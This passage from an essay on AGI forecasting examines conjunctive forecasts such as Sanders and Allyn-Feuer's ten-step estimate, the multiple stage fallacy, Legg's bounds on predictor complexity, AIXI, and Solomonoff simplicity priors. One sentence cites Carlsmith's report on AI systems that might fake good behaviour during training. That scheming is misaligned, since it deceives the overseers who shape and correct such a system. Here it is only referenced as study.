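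This is because each success is evidence that the methods work well. The first ability has a 60% chance. Given the first, the second has a 75% chance, and the third, fourth and fifth have chances of 84%, 88% and 89%, each given all the earlier ones. Multiplying by 60% every time would ignore the evidence from the earlier successes.

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and statistical analyses of their scores tend to find a general factor behind much of the variation. This counts strongly against treating, say, mathematics, programming and reading comprehension as independent, but it doesn't show that every remaining ability will arrive with the rest. The analyses give no direct information about abilities that all models still lack, because every model scores zero on them and identical scores can't correlate with other scores. They also compare models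 with one another, while a forecaster wants to know whether abilities will cross a threshold by the same date. Two abilities could improve together in every new model and still cross their thresholds ten years apart, if one threshold is much further away.

So 60% is a better starting point than 7.8% for abilities that models learn from similar data by similar methods. The answer could be well below 60% if the collection includes a quite different ability, such as skilled physical work.

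### Davidson's conjunctive and sequential models

Davidson gives several ways of dividing AGI into parts. AGI could mean automating driving, teaching and consulting, or reaching human level at vision, language, planning and social skills. He argues that a model with a single hurdle is accurate only if all such parts are highly correlated, and that a conjunctive model is better if even two are roughly independent.

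His conjunctive model treats each part as he had treated AGI as a whole, giving each the same first-trial probability and one virtual success. The chance of completing *k* independent parts by a given year is therefore the chance of completing one of them, raised to the power *k*. When he updates on the fact that AGI did not exist in 2020, he assumes only that at least one part was still missing.

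Surprisingly, dividing AGI into parts raises his forecast for 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is 4.2% for one part, 5.4% for two, and 6.9% for 100.

This happens because Davidson fixes the chance of AGI within the first century of work at about 25%. With two parts, each must then have a first-trial probability of about 1/100. The chance of finishing both in 1957 is only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 in the single-hurdle model, so more of the 25% must fall in later years. The yearly chance starts very low, rises, overtakes that of the single-hurdle model after 25 to 50 years, and then slowly declines. Davidson finds this more believable, since AGI surely had a better chance in 1970 than in 1957.

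He holds the 25% fixed because the past technologies he used to choose 1/300 probably needed several separate achievements too, so he had already allowed for this difficulty. A forecaster who hadn't allowed for it should lower the first-century figure. If she kept 1/300 for each of two parts, her forecast for 2036 would fall from 4.2% to 1.4%. Extra conditions should therefore lower a prior only if the reference class didn't already include them, because a forecaster who starts from the frequency of complex past projects and then discounts for AGI's complexity counts the complexity twice.

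In the sequential model, the parts must be completed one after another, at most one per trial. This makes success even less likely in the early years and more likely in the later ones. With ten steps, the yearly chance of success overtakes that of the single-hurdle model after about 50 years, and from then on the two models agree to within a factor of about two. They agree because Davidson makes no assumption about how many steps remain, so there might be only one left.

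The forecast can become very low if someone claims to know how many parts remain. In an appendix, Davidson supposes that a known number of parts are still missing after 64 years of attempts, and gives every part a first-trial probability of 1/2, the generous value from Laplace's rule.

| Parts still missing at the end of 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all are completed by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
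| Chance that all are completed by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

These numbers would be the same if AGI had started with 1,000 parts and researchers had already completed 997 of them. An ordinary person would take 997 successes as a sign that the last three were probably feasible. But the model assumes the parts are independent, so the successes don't change the probability of completing the rest. Davidson calls this assumption "fairly unrealistic" and presents the example partly to show how aggressive it is.

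He describes another way to get a very low forecast, with a first-trial probability of 1/1000, 100 independent parts, and a fixed chance of success over 500 years instead of 100. This amounts to believing that a century of work has a negligible chance of producing AGI. He thinks it is unreasonable to be confident of this but reasonable to give it some weight, which he does by raising the weight on AGI being impossible.

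### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer made the best-known forecast of this type in a 2023 essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a competition run by Open Philanthropy, which had also published Davidson's report. The essay uses Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AGI, which Sanders paraphrases as AI doing nearly all human work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each by 2043, given that the earlier ones hold.

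| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
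| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Critics pointed out that many of these conditions are correlated. Cheap AGI, for instance, would give investors a strong reason to build more chip factories. The authors agree, but say their estimates already account for this. Their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed the earlier conditions were met. So they didn't multiply independent probabilities, as in the 7.8% example, although they may still have allowed too little for the correlation.

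Another objection concerns the last five rows, which together imply a 62% chance of derailment. If the first five conditions have only about a 1% chance of holding by 2043, then when they do hold, they probably do so only just in time, leaving almost no time for a war or pandemic to interfere afterwards. Sanders replies that the derailments come before transformative AGI. The first five rows give the chance of success in a world without derailments, and the last five give the chance that a world otherwise on course avoids them.

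This reading is coherent, but it is hard to apply consistently. The critic noticed that the essay sometimes assumes AGI already exists when it estimates the risk of derailment, as with pandemics that AI helps create. Sanders answers that AGI would probably come well before *transformative* AGI, so both assumptions can hold. Even so, a world on course for transformative AGI in 2035 could lose several years to a war and still reach it by 2043, and that world should count as a success in the derailment figures.

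The dispute about derailment has a limited effect on the total, because removing all five derailments raises it only from 0.4% to 1.1%. The total is low mostly because of the second and third rows, which together reduce 60% to 3.8%.

Critics argued that AI systems can already learn from vast amounts of data in parallel. Sanders says that the essay considered this but declined to treat it as certain. He thinks the slow part is the whole cycle of deploying a system, collecting data on how it behaves, retraining it and redeploying it, rather than the model update itself. He points out that self-driving cars have taken much longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. This example is a good reason for caution about physical tasks, but it is weaker for tasks done entirely on computers, where a system can practise many times at once.

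The strict definition also lowers the estimates considerably. One commenter said the estimates made more sense as a claim that there will probably be *some* task AI can't do, which is a poor measure of economic impact. Sanders agreed, and said he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for looser goals, such as AI as smart as humans or AI that raises world output by more than 100%. He thinks the odds of AGI by 2043 are "much, much higher" than those of transformative AGI.

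The 0.4% is therefore the wrong prior for the first highly capable agent, which could exist without cheap robots, a massive expansion of chip production, or a cost below that of a human. The first row, at 60%, is closer to an estimate of whether such an agent will exist, although somebody would still have to build and run the system after inventing the algorithms.

The forecast also depends heavily on the date. The essay gives transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders's quick guess for 2053 is 3%, more than seven times the figure for 2043. He expects the yearly chance of success to be very low at first, rise in the medium term, and then decline as continued failure suggests that some ingredient is missing. The yearly chance in Davidson's conjunctive model has the same shape, but Sanders places the rise in the future. He concedes that the rise may not come within 20 years, and says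 he is much more open-minded about 40.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, written long before this essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this whole style of reasoning. His main example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. At 50% each, the remaining two stages would have given him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

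Yudkowsky blames three errors. People multiply the probabilities of the stages without assuming, for each one, that the earlier stages succeeded, or they say they assume this but don't revise their picture of the world enough. They treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could be reached without it. And they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look improbable, which will tempt a sceptic who wants a low answer to add more.

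Silver's case shows the first error clearly. Giving Trump a 25% chance after four victories means having learned nothing from them. A 74% chance of passing both remaining stages requires something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, and Yudkowsky notes how overconfident those figures would have sounded without the market to support them.

Readers objected to the word "fallacy". The conjunction rule is a theorem, and breaking an event into stages is an ordinary way to think about it. One participant in a forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project, recalled that its best forecasters did this all the time. A label also makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without finding the mistake in it. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, as an egregious case. Kaufman answered him in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and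 several readers couldn't see which of the three errors Kaufman had made. Kaufman had already revised his model by removing the stages he thought very likely to succeed and most of the probability he had set aside for unspecified failures.

Yet one reader sympathetic to Yudkowsky used the same estimate to show how hard it is to condition properly. Kaufman's list had about 30 probabilities and implied roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody develops the technology for revival. A forecaster has to think of that explanation and account for it when estimating the later probabilities.

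Sanders says that he and Allyn-Feuer were well aware of the multiple stage fallacy, and he thanked a critic for naming particular stages instead of just invoking it. Some of his concessions nevertheless fit Yudkowsky's diagnosis. He accepts that the essay may have overestimated the danger of a war over Taiwan because it was too anchored to where chips are made today. The estimate for that stage is supposed to assume that chip production has already expanded massively, very possibly in other countries. He also told a commenter that the essay assigned no explicit probability to certain other scenarios, and that including them would lead to much higher numbers.

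The robot row may involve the second error. If AI systems could do most research by 2035, they could help design the robots, so capable robots might still be built even if ordinary robotics research failed. The estimate does include some speed-up of later progress from early AGI, but its critics expect a much larger effect.

The third error concerns the essay's view that a total above 10% would need unreasonably high probabilities. Ten conditions multiply to 10% if each has a probability of about 79%. The probabilities in the essay's table multiply to 0.4%, and their geometric mean is about 58%. Neither 79% nor 58% sounds unreasonable for a single condition, given that all the earlier ones have been met. But choosing between them changes the forecast by a factor of 25, which is a good reason not to give the 0.4% much weight.

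Dividing an event into parts can also make its probability too high. Someone who lists ten supposedly independent routes to AGI and gives each a modest 10% chance gets a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by estimating the event's probability directly before dividing it up. If the two estimates differ widely, she should find the stage or route responsible before trusting either.

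## Checking whether greater capability requires greater complexity

The first premise of the argument from simplicity is that more capable agents are more complex. One version of this is true by definition. On a scale where each level includes the ones below it, the shortest program that reaches at least level 4 can't be shorter than the shortest program that reaches at least level 3, but it could be longer by any amount. If level 4 takes one more bit, a rule that halves the probability for each added bit makes level 4 half as probable as level 3. If level 4 takes a thousand more bits, the same rule makes it practically impossible.

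Programs that reach *exactly* a given level needn't follow this order. A few hundred lines of code could play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation to the end of the game, though this would take an impossibly long time in practice. A program that plays exactly like a particular club player would probably be longer, because it would have to describe that player's habits and blind spots.

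### A proof that powerful predictors are complex

The question of whether greater capability requires greater complexity has an exact answer for one kind of capability, predicting sequences. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program could generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and always produces a guess at the next symbol. It has *learned to predict* a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg puts no limit on the predictor's running time, memory or data.

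Some predictors can learn sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, the shortest program for a sequence of a million random bits followed by only zeros is about a million bits long, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no errors after the random bits.

However, every predictor fails completely on some sequence. A generator can produce that sequence by running the predictor on the symbols so far, starting with none, and always choosing the opposite of its guess. For instance, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat is wrong about every symbol of the simple sequence 101010…. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help much, because the generator can estimate which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and choose that one, so the predictor does no better than chance.

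The program that generates this contradicting sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to flip each guess. If *K* is the predictor's description length, the program has at most *K* + *c* bits, where the constant *c* is the same for all predictors. Now suppose that a predictor can learn every sequence whose shortest program has *n* bits or fewer. It can't learn its own contradicting sequence, so the shortest program for that sequence must have more than *n* bits. Therefore *K* + *c* is greater than *n*, or

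*K* > *n* − *c*

Legg also showed that this limit is nearly exact. He described a predictor that learns every sequence up to *n* bits and for which

*K* < *n* + 1 + 2 log₂(*n* + 1) + *c*′

where *c*′ is another constant. If *n* is 1000, the shortest predictor has between 1000 and 1021 bits, apart from the constants.

His predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and copies the output of one that has matched the sequence so far. Some programs get stuck and never produce another symbol, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Legg therefore built into the predictor the number of programs that never get stuck. Once that many programs have produced enough output, the predictor can ignore the rest. This number takes up nearly all of the predictor's length.

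On this scale of capability, the first premise is true, and extending the predictor's range by one bit takes about one more bit of description. Legg applied the same conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring a reward. He also proved that above some value of *n*, probably around 1000, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor has this range.

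### Very slow sequences

Learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity is a much stricter requirement than any definition of AGI sets. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, then each person also has a contradicting sequence, yet people can still do their jobs.

Legg traced the need for complexity to sequences that take extraordinarily long to compute. Suppose that a program needs fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the *n*th symbol, for every *n* beyond some point. This limit is generous, since by the 300th symbol it allows more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. One fixed, short predictor can learn all such sequences, however long the programs that generate them. After *n* symbols, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, then copies the next symbol from the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data. Legg noted that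 the result still holds with a much faster-growing limit, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

So if we ignore limits on computing time, and the task is to predict sequences that anyone could feasibly generate, greater capability requires no description length beyond that of this one predictor.

The predictor would be useless in practice, though. To predict the symbol after the first 100, it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. It also wouldn't run a million-bit program until it had received a million symbols, so it could make a huge number of mistakes first. It still meets Legg's definition, which requires only that the mistakes eventually stop.

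The theorem is still relevant to practical systems even though the hardest sequences are slow to generate. Flipping a predictor's guess takes almost no time, so the sequence that contradicts a fast predictor is also fast to generate. Legg pointed out that his lower limit therefore also applies to complexity measures that count running time. A predictor that learns a very wide range of sequences has to be long or slow.

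But a sequence that contradicts a predictor comes from a program that contains a copy of that predictor. An AI agent might face something similar if an opponent stole its code and simulated each of its moves in advance. The agent has no reason to expect this from the weather or a company's accounts.

### Short definitions of ideal agents

An extremely capable system can have a very short definition. One example is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It takes every program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. According to Legg, it rapidly learns to make optimal predictions for any computable sequence, including those with a random element.

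Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this to an agent that acts, and no agent gets a higher Legg-Hutter score. AIXI considers possible future sequences of actions and observations, uses Solomonoff's method to estimate how likely each observation is, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

Both definitions fit into a few lines of mathematics, but no computer can run either of them. AIXI is particularly hard to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that is certain to settle on the right one eventually. They also found a slightly suboptimal version for which such a program exists, but someone running it might never know whether its current guess was final.

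AIXI therefore isn't a counterexample to the first premise. No program produces it, so it has no description length at all.

A version with limits on time and length is a fairer test. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) describes an agent that considers every program of at most *l* bits that takes at most *t* steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will obtain. A program could be chosen just because its estimate is too high, so the agent admits only programs for which it has found a proof, up to some maximum length, that they never overestimate. It then takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

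The resulting agent does at least as well as any program that meets these conditions, but each decision takes about 2^*l* × *t* steps. If *l* is 1000 bits, or 125 characters of text, the agent needs around 10³⁰¹ times as long as those programs. Before it starts, it also has to search through all the possible proofs, which takes time that grows exponentially with their maximum length.

The agent's own program is short, and it hardly grows as the competition gets tougher, because *l* appears in it only as a number. Raising *l* from a thousand to a trillion adds about 30 bits to the program, while the competitors grow from the size of a text message to 125 gigabytes. At one halving per bit, 30 bits would reduce a probability by a factor of about a billion, but they are still tiny compared with a trillion bits. A round number such as 10¹² adds even less, because it has a shorter description than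 most numbers of its size.

The agent saves program length by running for longer. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes the ideal agent as one that is at least as intelligent as every program with the same time limit as its own. He doubts that such an agent exists and thinks we can realistically hope only for one that takes 2^*l* times as long. If we measured complexity as program length plus the base-2 logarithm of running time, the factor of 2^*l* would add *l* bits, about as many as the agent saved by not containing an *l*-bit program.

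### Training programs and trained systems

A short program can also produce something enormous. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program that sets up an artificial biology, runs a competition among 10⁴⁴ simulated organisms and prints the winner. The winner might look extremely intricate, but its description length is no greater than the program's, because the program is itself a description of the winner.

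He makes the same point about the universe. The laws of physics might take about 500 bits to write down, and a program containing them could generate every galaxy and civilisation that will ever exist. A program that printed only the Earth would be much longer, because it would also need to specify the Earth's location in the universe.

Yudkowsky responds to the argument that an AI system can't improve itself without outside information. According to this argument, a closed system can't increase its description length, and greater intelligence requires greater description length. He accepts the claim about closed systems, provided they have no source of true randomness, but rejects the claim about intelligence.

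The argument relies on a theorem much like Legg's, about programs that determine whether other programs ever halt. A solver that can do this for every program up to a certain size must be at least about that size. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem only sets an upper limit on what a solver of a given size can do. He would be astonished if a 500-state Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, solved the problem for all machines with up to 50 states. Adding length also doesn't necessarily add ability. "Swallowing a bucket of random bits" would make a system more complex but no better at mathematics.

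AI developers also write one program to produce another when they write a training program, which adjusts the parameters of a neural network, often billions of them. DeepMind's AlphaZero system became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The trained network is a large file, but a recipe for it needs only the training code, the rules, a seed for the random-number generator and the number of training steps. The network is far stronger after several hundred thousand steps than after a few thousand, yet the two recipes differ only in the number of steps, and any number up to a million fits into 20 bits.

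In practice, small timing differences between processors can slightly change the result of a training run, so this recipe might not recreate exactly the same network. Describing that exact network would take extra bits to record the accidents of its training run. These bits resemble Yudkowsky's bucket, because another run would produce different parameters but about the same skill. A forecaster who wants to know whether *any* system will pass a threshold should use the length of the shortest program for any system that passes, not the description length of the one developers build.

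Language models are more complicated because they learn from text that people wrote, so the recipe has to include the text:

description length of the model ≤ training code + compressed training data + random choices + a constant

With trillions of words of data, this upper limit can be very high. The model's actual description length may be far lower, since a model retains only part of its training data. The limit can rise a lot if developers improve capability by adding new data, but it hardly changes if they do so by training a larger network for longer on the same data.

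### Unlimited power and the complexity of a designer

Philosophers of religion have long disputed whether great power requires complexity. Richard Swinburne argues that God's existence probably explains the universe, largely because this explanation is simpler than the alternatives. *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (Swinburne, 2011) describes God as having no parts and just one essential property, everlasting omnipotence.

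Swinburne thinks a human-like god with some particular amount of power would be less simple than a god with infinite power. Internet Infidels' *Revisiting Infinity* quotes his comparison with physics, in which he says it is simpler to suppose that a particle has zero mass or infinite velocity than to give it some large finite value. He says we can understand an infinite velocity without knowing what a googolplex is.

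The biologist Richard Dawkins thinks this is absurd. In *Dawkins On Swinburne*, a newspaper review first published in 1996, Dawkins (2015) objects that a God who continuously monitors and controls every particle "is not going to be simple". He adds that this God must attend to every human being's prayers. In *Why There Almost Certainly Is No God*, Dawkins (2006) argues that a designer must be at least as improbable as the thing it designs. On his account, intelligent beings appear late in the universe, through evolution or another gradual process with simple beginnings.

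Plantinga (2007), in *Excerpts from Alvin Plantinga's review of The God Delusion*, restates Dawkins's premise as the claim that a designer must contain at least as much information as the thing it designs. *Who designed the designer* criticises Dawkins's 2006 book for being vague about why a designer must be complex at all.

Why Evolution Is True's *Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (2023) quotes Dawkins's later definition of complexity as the minimum number of bits needed to describe a thing. A centipede is simpler than a lobster because we can describe one of its middle segments and then say "repeat", whereas most of a lobster's segments differ from one another. By the same reasoning, a data centre with 100,000 identical chips is hardly more complex than one with 1,000, although it can run much more capable systems.

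With this definition, Dawkins is right that a designer is at least as complex as its product, apart from a constant, if the designer uses no outside information or random choices. This is because a description of such a designer is also a description of whatever it produces. But this minimum can be very low. If the whole universe unfolds from 500 bits of physics, its designer needs only about 500 bits, however many galaxies there are. Swinburne makes a similar point in a footnote, saying that complicated consequences don't make a hypothesis less simple.

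The other qualification is that a designer can take in information. A short training program can turn a large library into a language model far more complex than the program. This also bears on Dawkins's objection that God would have to read the thoughts of seven billion people at once. His objection is a reason to think that such a being holds a great deal of information at any moment, but a short program can do the same if it has a large memory and something to copy.

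Swinburne's claim about infinity is partly right if we count bits. "No limit" has a shorter description than most particular limits, since a typical number with a million digits takes more than three million bits to write down. But some enormous finite numbers, such as a googolplex, also have very short descriptions. So unlimited power isn't simpler than every large but limited amount of power.

A short definition of unlimited power also doesn't guarantee that a program could have it. "Able to do anything logically possible" is only a few words long, just as AIXI can be defined in a few lines. Swinburne's argument doesn't require such a program to be possible, because he isn't claiming that anyone built God, but a forecast about AI does.

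Some of Dawkins's critics use "simplicity" in a different sense. Butterflies and Wheels' *You need a better first step* quotes the philosopher Gary Gutting, who objected that Dawkins treats God as complex in the way that material things are, with many parts related in complicated ways. The traditional view is that God has no parts. Dawkins, in *Whatever “Divine Simplicity” means to Theologians*, replies that Swinburne himself uses "simplicity" in the scientific sense. Whoever is right about God, an AI system has parts, so Gutting's objection doesn't apply to it.

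### Choosing a measure of complexity

People can agree about all the mathematics and still disagree about the first premise, because they have different measures in mind.

| Measure of complexity | What it counts | Does it rise with capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of definition | Symbols needed to define the agent, whether or not a computer could run it | Not necessarily: unlimited capability can have a shorter definition than a particular limited level |
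| Description length | Bits in the shortest program, with unlimited running time | By about one bit per bit of range in Legg's worst case, but hardly at all for sequences that are feasible to generate |
| Length with a charge for time | Bits in the program, plus a penalty for slow running | Yes, for the range of sequences a predictor can learn |
| File size | Bits that developers store for the trained system | Often, but newer models regularly outperform larger, older ones |
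| Number of different parts | Components that a description can't cover by saying "repeat" | Not if the improvement comes from more copies of the same part |

The most useful measure of complexity for forecasting real systems is probably the length of the shortest program that reaches capability *c* in at most *t* steps per decision. With *t* fixed, this length can't fall as *c* rises, and there are good reasons to expect it to grow. For example, chess programs can use tables that give the perfect move in every position with seven or fewer pieces. These tables take up many terabytes, although a short program could regenerate them from the rules. A program that has to move within a second doesn't have time to regenerate them, so it needs a stored copy or some other source of chess knowledge.

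Nobody seems to have estimated this length for anything like AGI. A working program would give an upper limit, but useful lower limits are very hard to prove. We therefore don't know whether an agent that outperforms every human expert needs ten more bits than one that matches a typical office worker, or ten billion more. The answer could also change as faster computers raise *t*, because the shortest program for a given capability can then get shorter but not longer.

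## Checking whether greater complexity lowers the probability

Even if more capable agents are more complex, the argument from simplicity still needs its second premise, that more complex things are less probable before we have any evidence about them. People who find this obvious are usually thinking of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs, is the best-known attempt to turn that advice into mathematics.

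### Halving the weight for each bit

The more pattern a string of 0s and 1s contains, the shorter its description can be. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares a string of a million 1s, which can be described completely in three words, with the results of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits to describe.

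To get Solomonoff's weights, imagine someone writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of *L* bits is 2^(−*L*), so each added bit halves it. Every program has to mark its own end, because otherwise the weights could add up to more than 1. The Solomonoff prior of a string *x* is the total weight of all the programs that print it, with or without something after it:

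*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

The shortest program usually accounts for much of this total, so *M*(*x*) is roughly 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the description length. A string that takes 30 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the prior probability of one that takes 20.

Lattimore and Hutter defend this bias for systems that learn from examples. If every possible way of labelling a set of items is equally probable, the labels a system has already seen carry no information about the others, so no method does better than guessing. On that assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. If labellings follow the Solomonoff prior instead, some method does beat guessing, at least when there are enough examples. Lattimore and Hutter admit that this result is extremely weak, but the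 sky example is enough to show that anyone who wants to learn from experience has to treat some patterns as more probable than others.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg sets out a more ambitious argument that many writings on the subject suggest. Solomonoff's method gives more weight to simpler extrapolations of past data, and there is a proof that the method generally leads to the truth, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth as well. Even if this argument works, it supports only a preference for simpler extrapolations and doesn't imply that complicated objects are rare.

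### The choice of computer

Description length depends on the programming language or, equivalently, the computer. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. But someone could design a language in which the second task is a built-in command and the first takes several lines.

A string's description lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Theorists usually ignore this constant because it doesn't grow with the string, but a forecaster can't, because she needs an actual number. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, two people who both follow Solomonoff's rule can disagree about a string's prior by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. They can also disagree about which of two agents is simpler if the agents' description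 lengths differ by only 20 bits in one of the languages.

One answer is that the choice of prior stops mattering as evidence comes in, because all Solomonoff priors eventually agree. Another problem is that no program can compute a Solomonoff prior, and defenders usually answer that people can use computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the two answers conflict, because different approximations don't always come to agree. A defender therefore has to give up either the guarantee of agreement or the hope of using the method in practice.

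Eventual agreement doesn't much help someone setting a prior for capable AI, because she wants a number before the evidence comes in, when the choice of language matters most. She could sensibly restrict herself to languages that seem natural, but then part of her prior would come from an informal sense of what is natural rather than from the theory.

### Why long hypotheses must eventually become improbable

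One argument for a weak simplicity prior doesn't depend on a choice of language. At most 100 mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability of 1% or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 100%, and at most a million can each have a probability of one in a million or more. So in any infinite list of exclusive hypotheses, all those beyond some point have a probability below 1%, all those beyond a later point have a probability below one in a million, and so on. If the list runs from short to long, sufficiently long hypotheses must be very improbable.

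This result is certain, but it has hardly any consequences for a forecast. It holds for any order of the list, including a random one, so it has no special connection with simplicity. It also doesn't determine how fast the probabilities fall. A prior that gives the *i*th hypothesis a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) adds up to 1 and gives the thousandth hypothesis about one chance in a million, while a prior that halves at every step gives it about one chance in 10³⁰¹. The probabilities could even rise for the first billion hypotheses before they started to fall.

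Counting programs by length seems to do better, but it limits only their average probability. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so their average probability can't exceed 2⁻ⁿ, which looks like Solomonoff's rule. A particular long string can still be very probable, and all the strings of a given length can together have a large probability. When programs get ten bits longer, there can be 1,024 times as many of them, so even if each one is 1,024 times less probable, the longer programs may together be just as probable as the shorter ones.

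Forecasts about AI are nearly always about groups of possible systems. "A system above the threshold will exist by the end of 2036" is true if any one of an enormous number of different systems exists by then. The only alternative is that no such system exists, so there are just two hypotheses, not an infinite list whose probabilities must eventually shrink toward zero.

*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* calls Solomonoff induction unsatisfying on its own as a reason to favour simple theories and presents hierarchical Bayes as a better approach. Hierarchical Bayes first divides the probability among families of theories, then spreads each family's share over its members. Suppose that "the data follow a straight line" and "the data follow a curve" get 50% each. There are many more curves than lines, so each particular curve gets less probability than each particular line.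 The penalty for complexity applies to the individual members, so if "highly capable agents" is a family, each possible agent can have a very low prior while the family has a high one.

### An object and the claim that it exists

The main problem with the second premise is that "complex things" can mean objects or claims, and under Solomonoff's weights a claim about an object isn't improbable just because the object is complex.

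It takes one sentence to claim that somewhere on Earth there is a file that no program shorter than a billion bits could produce, and the claim is almost certainly true. Anyone with a hardware random-number generator can fill a file with two billion random bits, and the file will almost certainly qualify. Although the chance of getting that exact file was one in 2 to the power of two billion, the chance of getting some file of this kind was close to 1.

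Measuring the length of the claim instead of the complexity of the object doesn't help either. "The system can plan, write software and drive" is about as long as "the system can plan, write software or drive", but the "and" version can't be more probable and may be far less so. A long claim can also have a probability of one half, such as one that takes a paragraph to identify a certain coin and then predicts that it will land heads. And adding "not" to a claim barely changes its length, so if "a highly capable agent will exist by 2036" were very improbable because of its length, "no highly capable agent will exist by 2036" would be very improbable too. But their probabilities have to add up to 1.

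Under Solomonoff's weighting, the prior of a claim is the total weight of all the programs that generate a complete history of observations in which the claim is true. The length of the claim is not part of this calculation, and a program doesn't need an extra line for each complicated object in the world it generates. If a few hundred bits of physics can generate every civilisation that will ever exist, as Yudkowsky imagines, they also generate whatever AI systems those civilisations build. To argue that this method gives capable AI a low prior, someone would have to show that the programs in which AI research fails have more total weight than those in which it succeeds. It's hard to see why a world in which researchers keep failing should have a shorter program.

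Defenders of the link between length and probability have two good replies, but neither is enough to support the premise. The first is that a claim that amounts to a complete recipe for the observations, such as "every symbol will be 0", has a probability of at least 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the length of the recipe. This is a lower limit on the probability, but the argument from simplicity requires an upper one. The second is that when many programs produce exactly the same output, their combined weight is at most a constant factor greater than that of the shortest one. Length therefore largely determines the prior of one complete output, but the worlds in which capable AI exists by 2036 don't share an output, because they differ in many other ways.

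A claim can also be "simple" merely because it commits people to little, like the forecast of rain this week. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. In his example of a town with a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" takes one bit of evidence to establish, which is enough to halve the possibilities. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes about 5.3 bits if 25 people fit that description. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that things simpler by some independent measure are also more probable.

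He also distinguishes the simplicity of a hypothesis about what training will produce from the simplicity of the algorithm that the trained model runs. The argument from simplicity conflates the two. Its premise is about the complexity of an agent's program, which is an independent measure, but its conclusion is about whether such an agent will exist. That hypothesis might be improbable, but the number of bits in the program doesn't show this.

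### A trillion parameters

Carlsmith puts the size of language models like GPT-4 at roughly a trillion parameters. If a developer stores a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, the file has 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Someone who halves the probability for every bit of the file would give the model a prior of

2^(−8,000,000,000,000)

which is a decimal point followed by about 2.4 trillion zeros. Yet models of this size exist.

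Part of the error is using file size instead of description length. If the developer saved the same model at 16 bits per parameter, its prior would drop to 2^(−16 trillion), even though neither the model nor its chances of existing would have changed.

Using the exact description length wouldn't fix the calculation, however, because it would still be about one particular file. A terabyte of random noise gets the same naive prior as a terabyte that can write software, so the penalty can't depend much on capability. The 8 trillion bits measure how much information somebody needs to pick out this file from all files of the same size. Downloading the file supplies that information, but a short news report is enough to learn that *some* capable model of this size exists.

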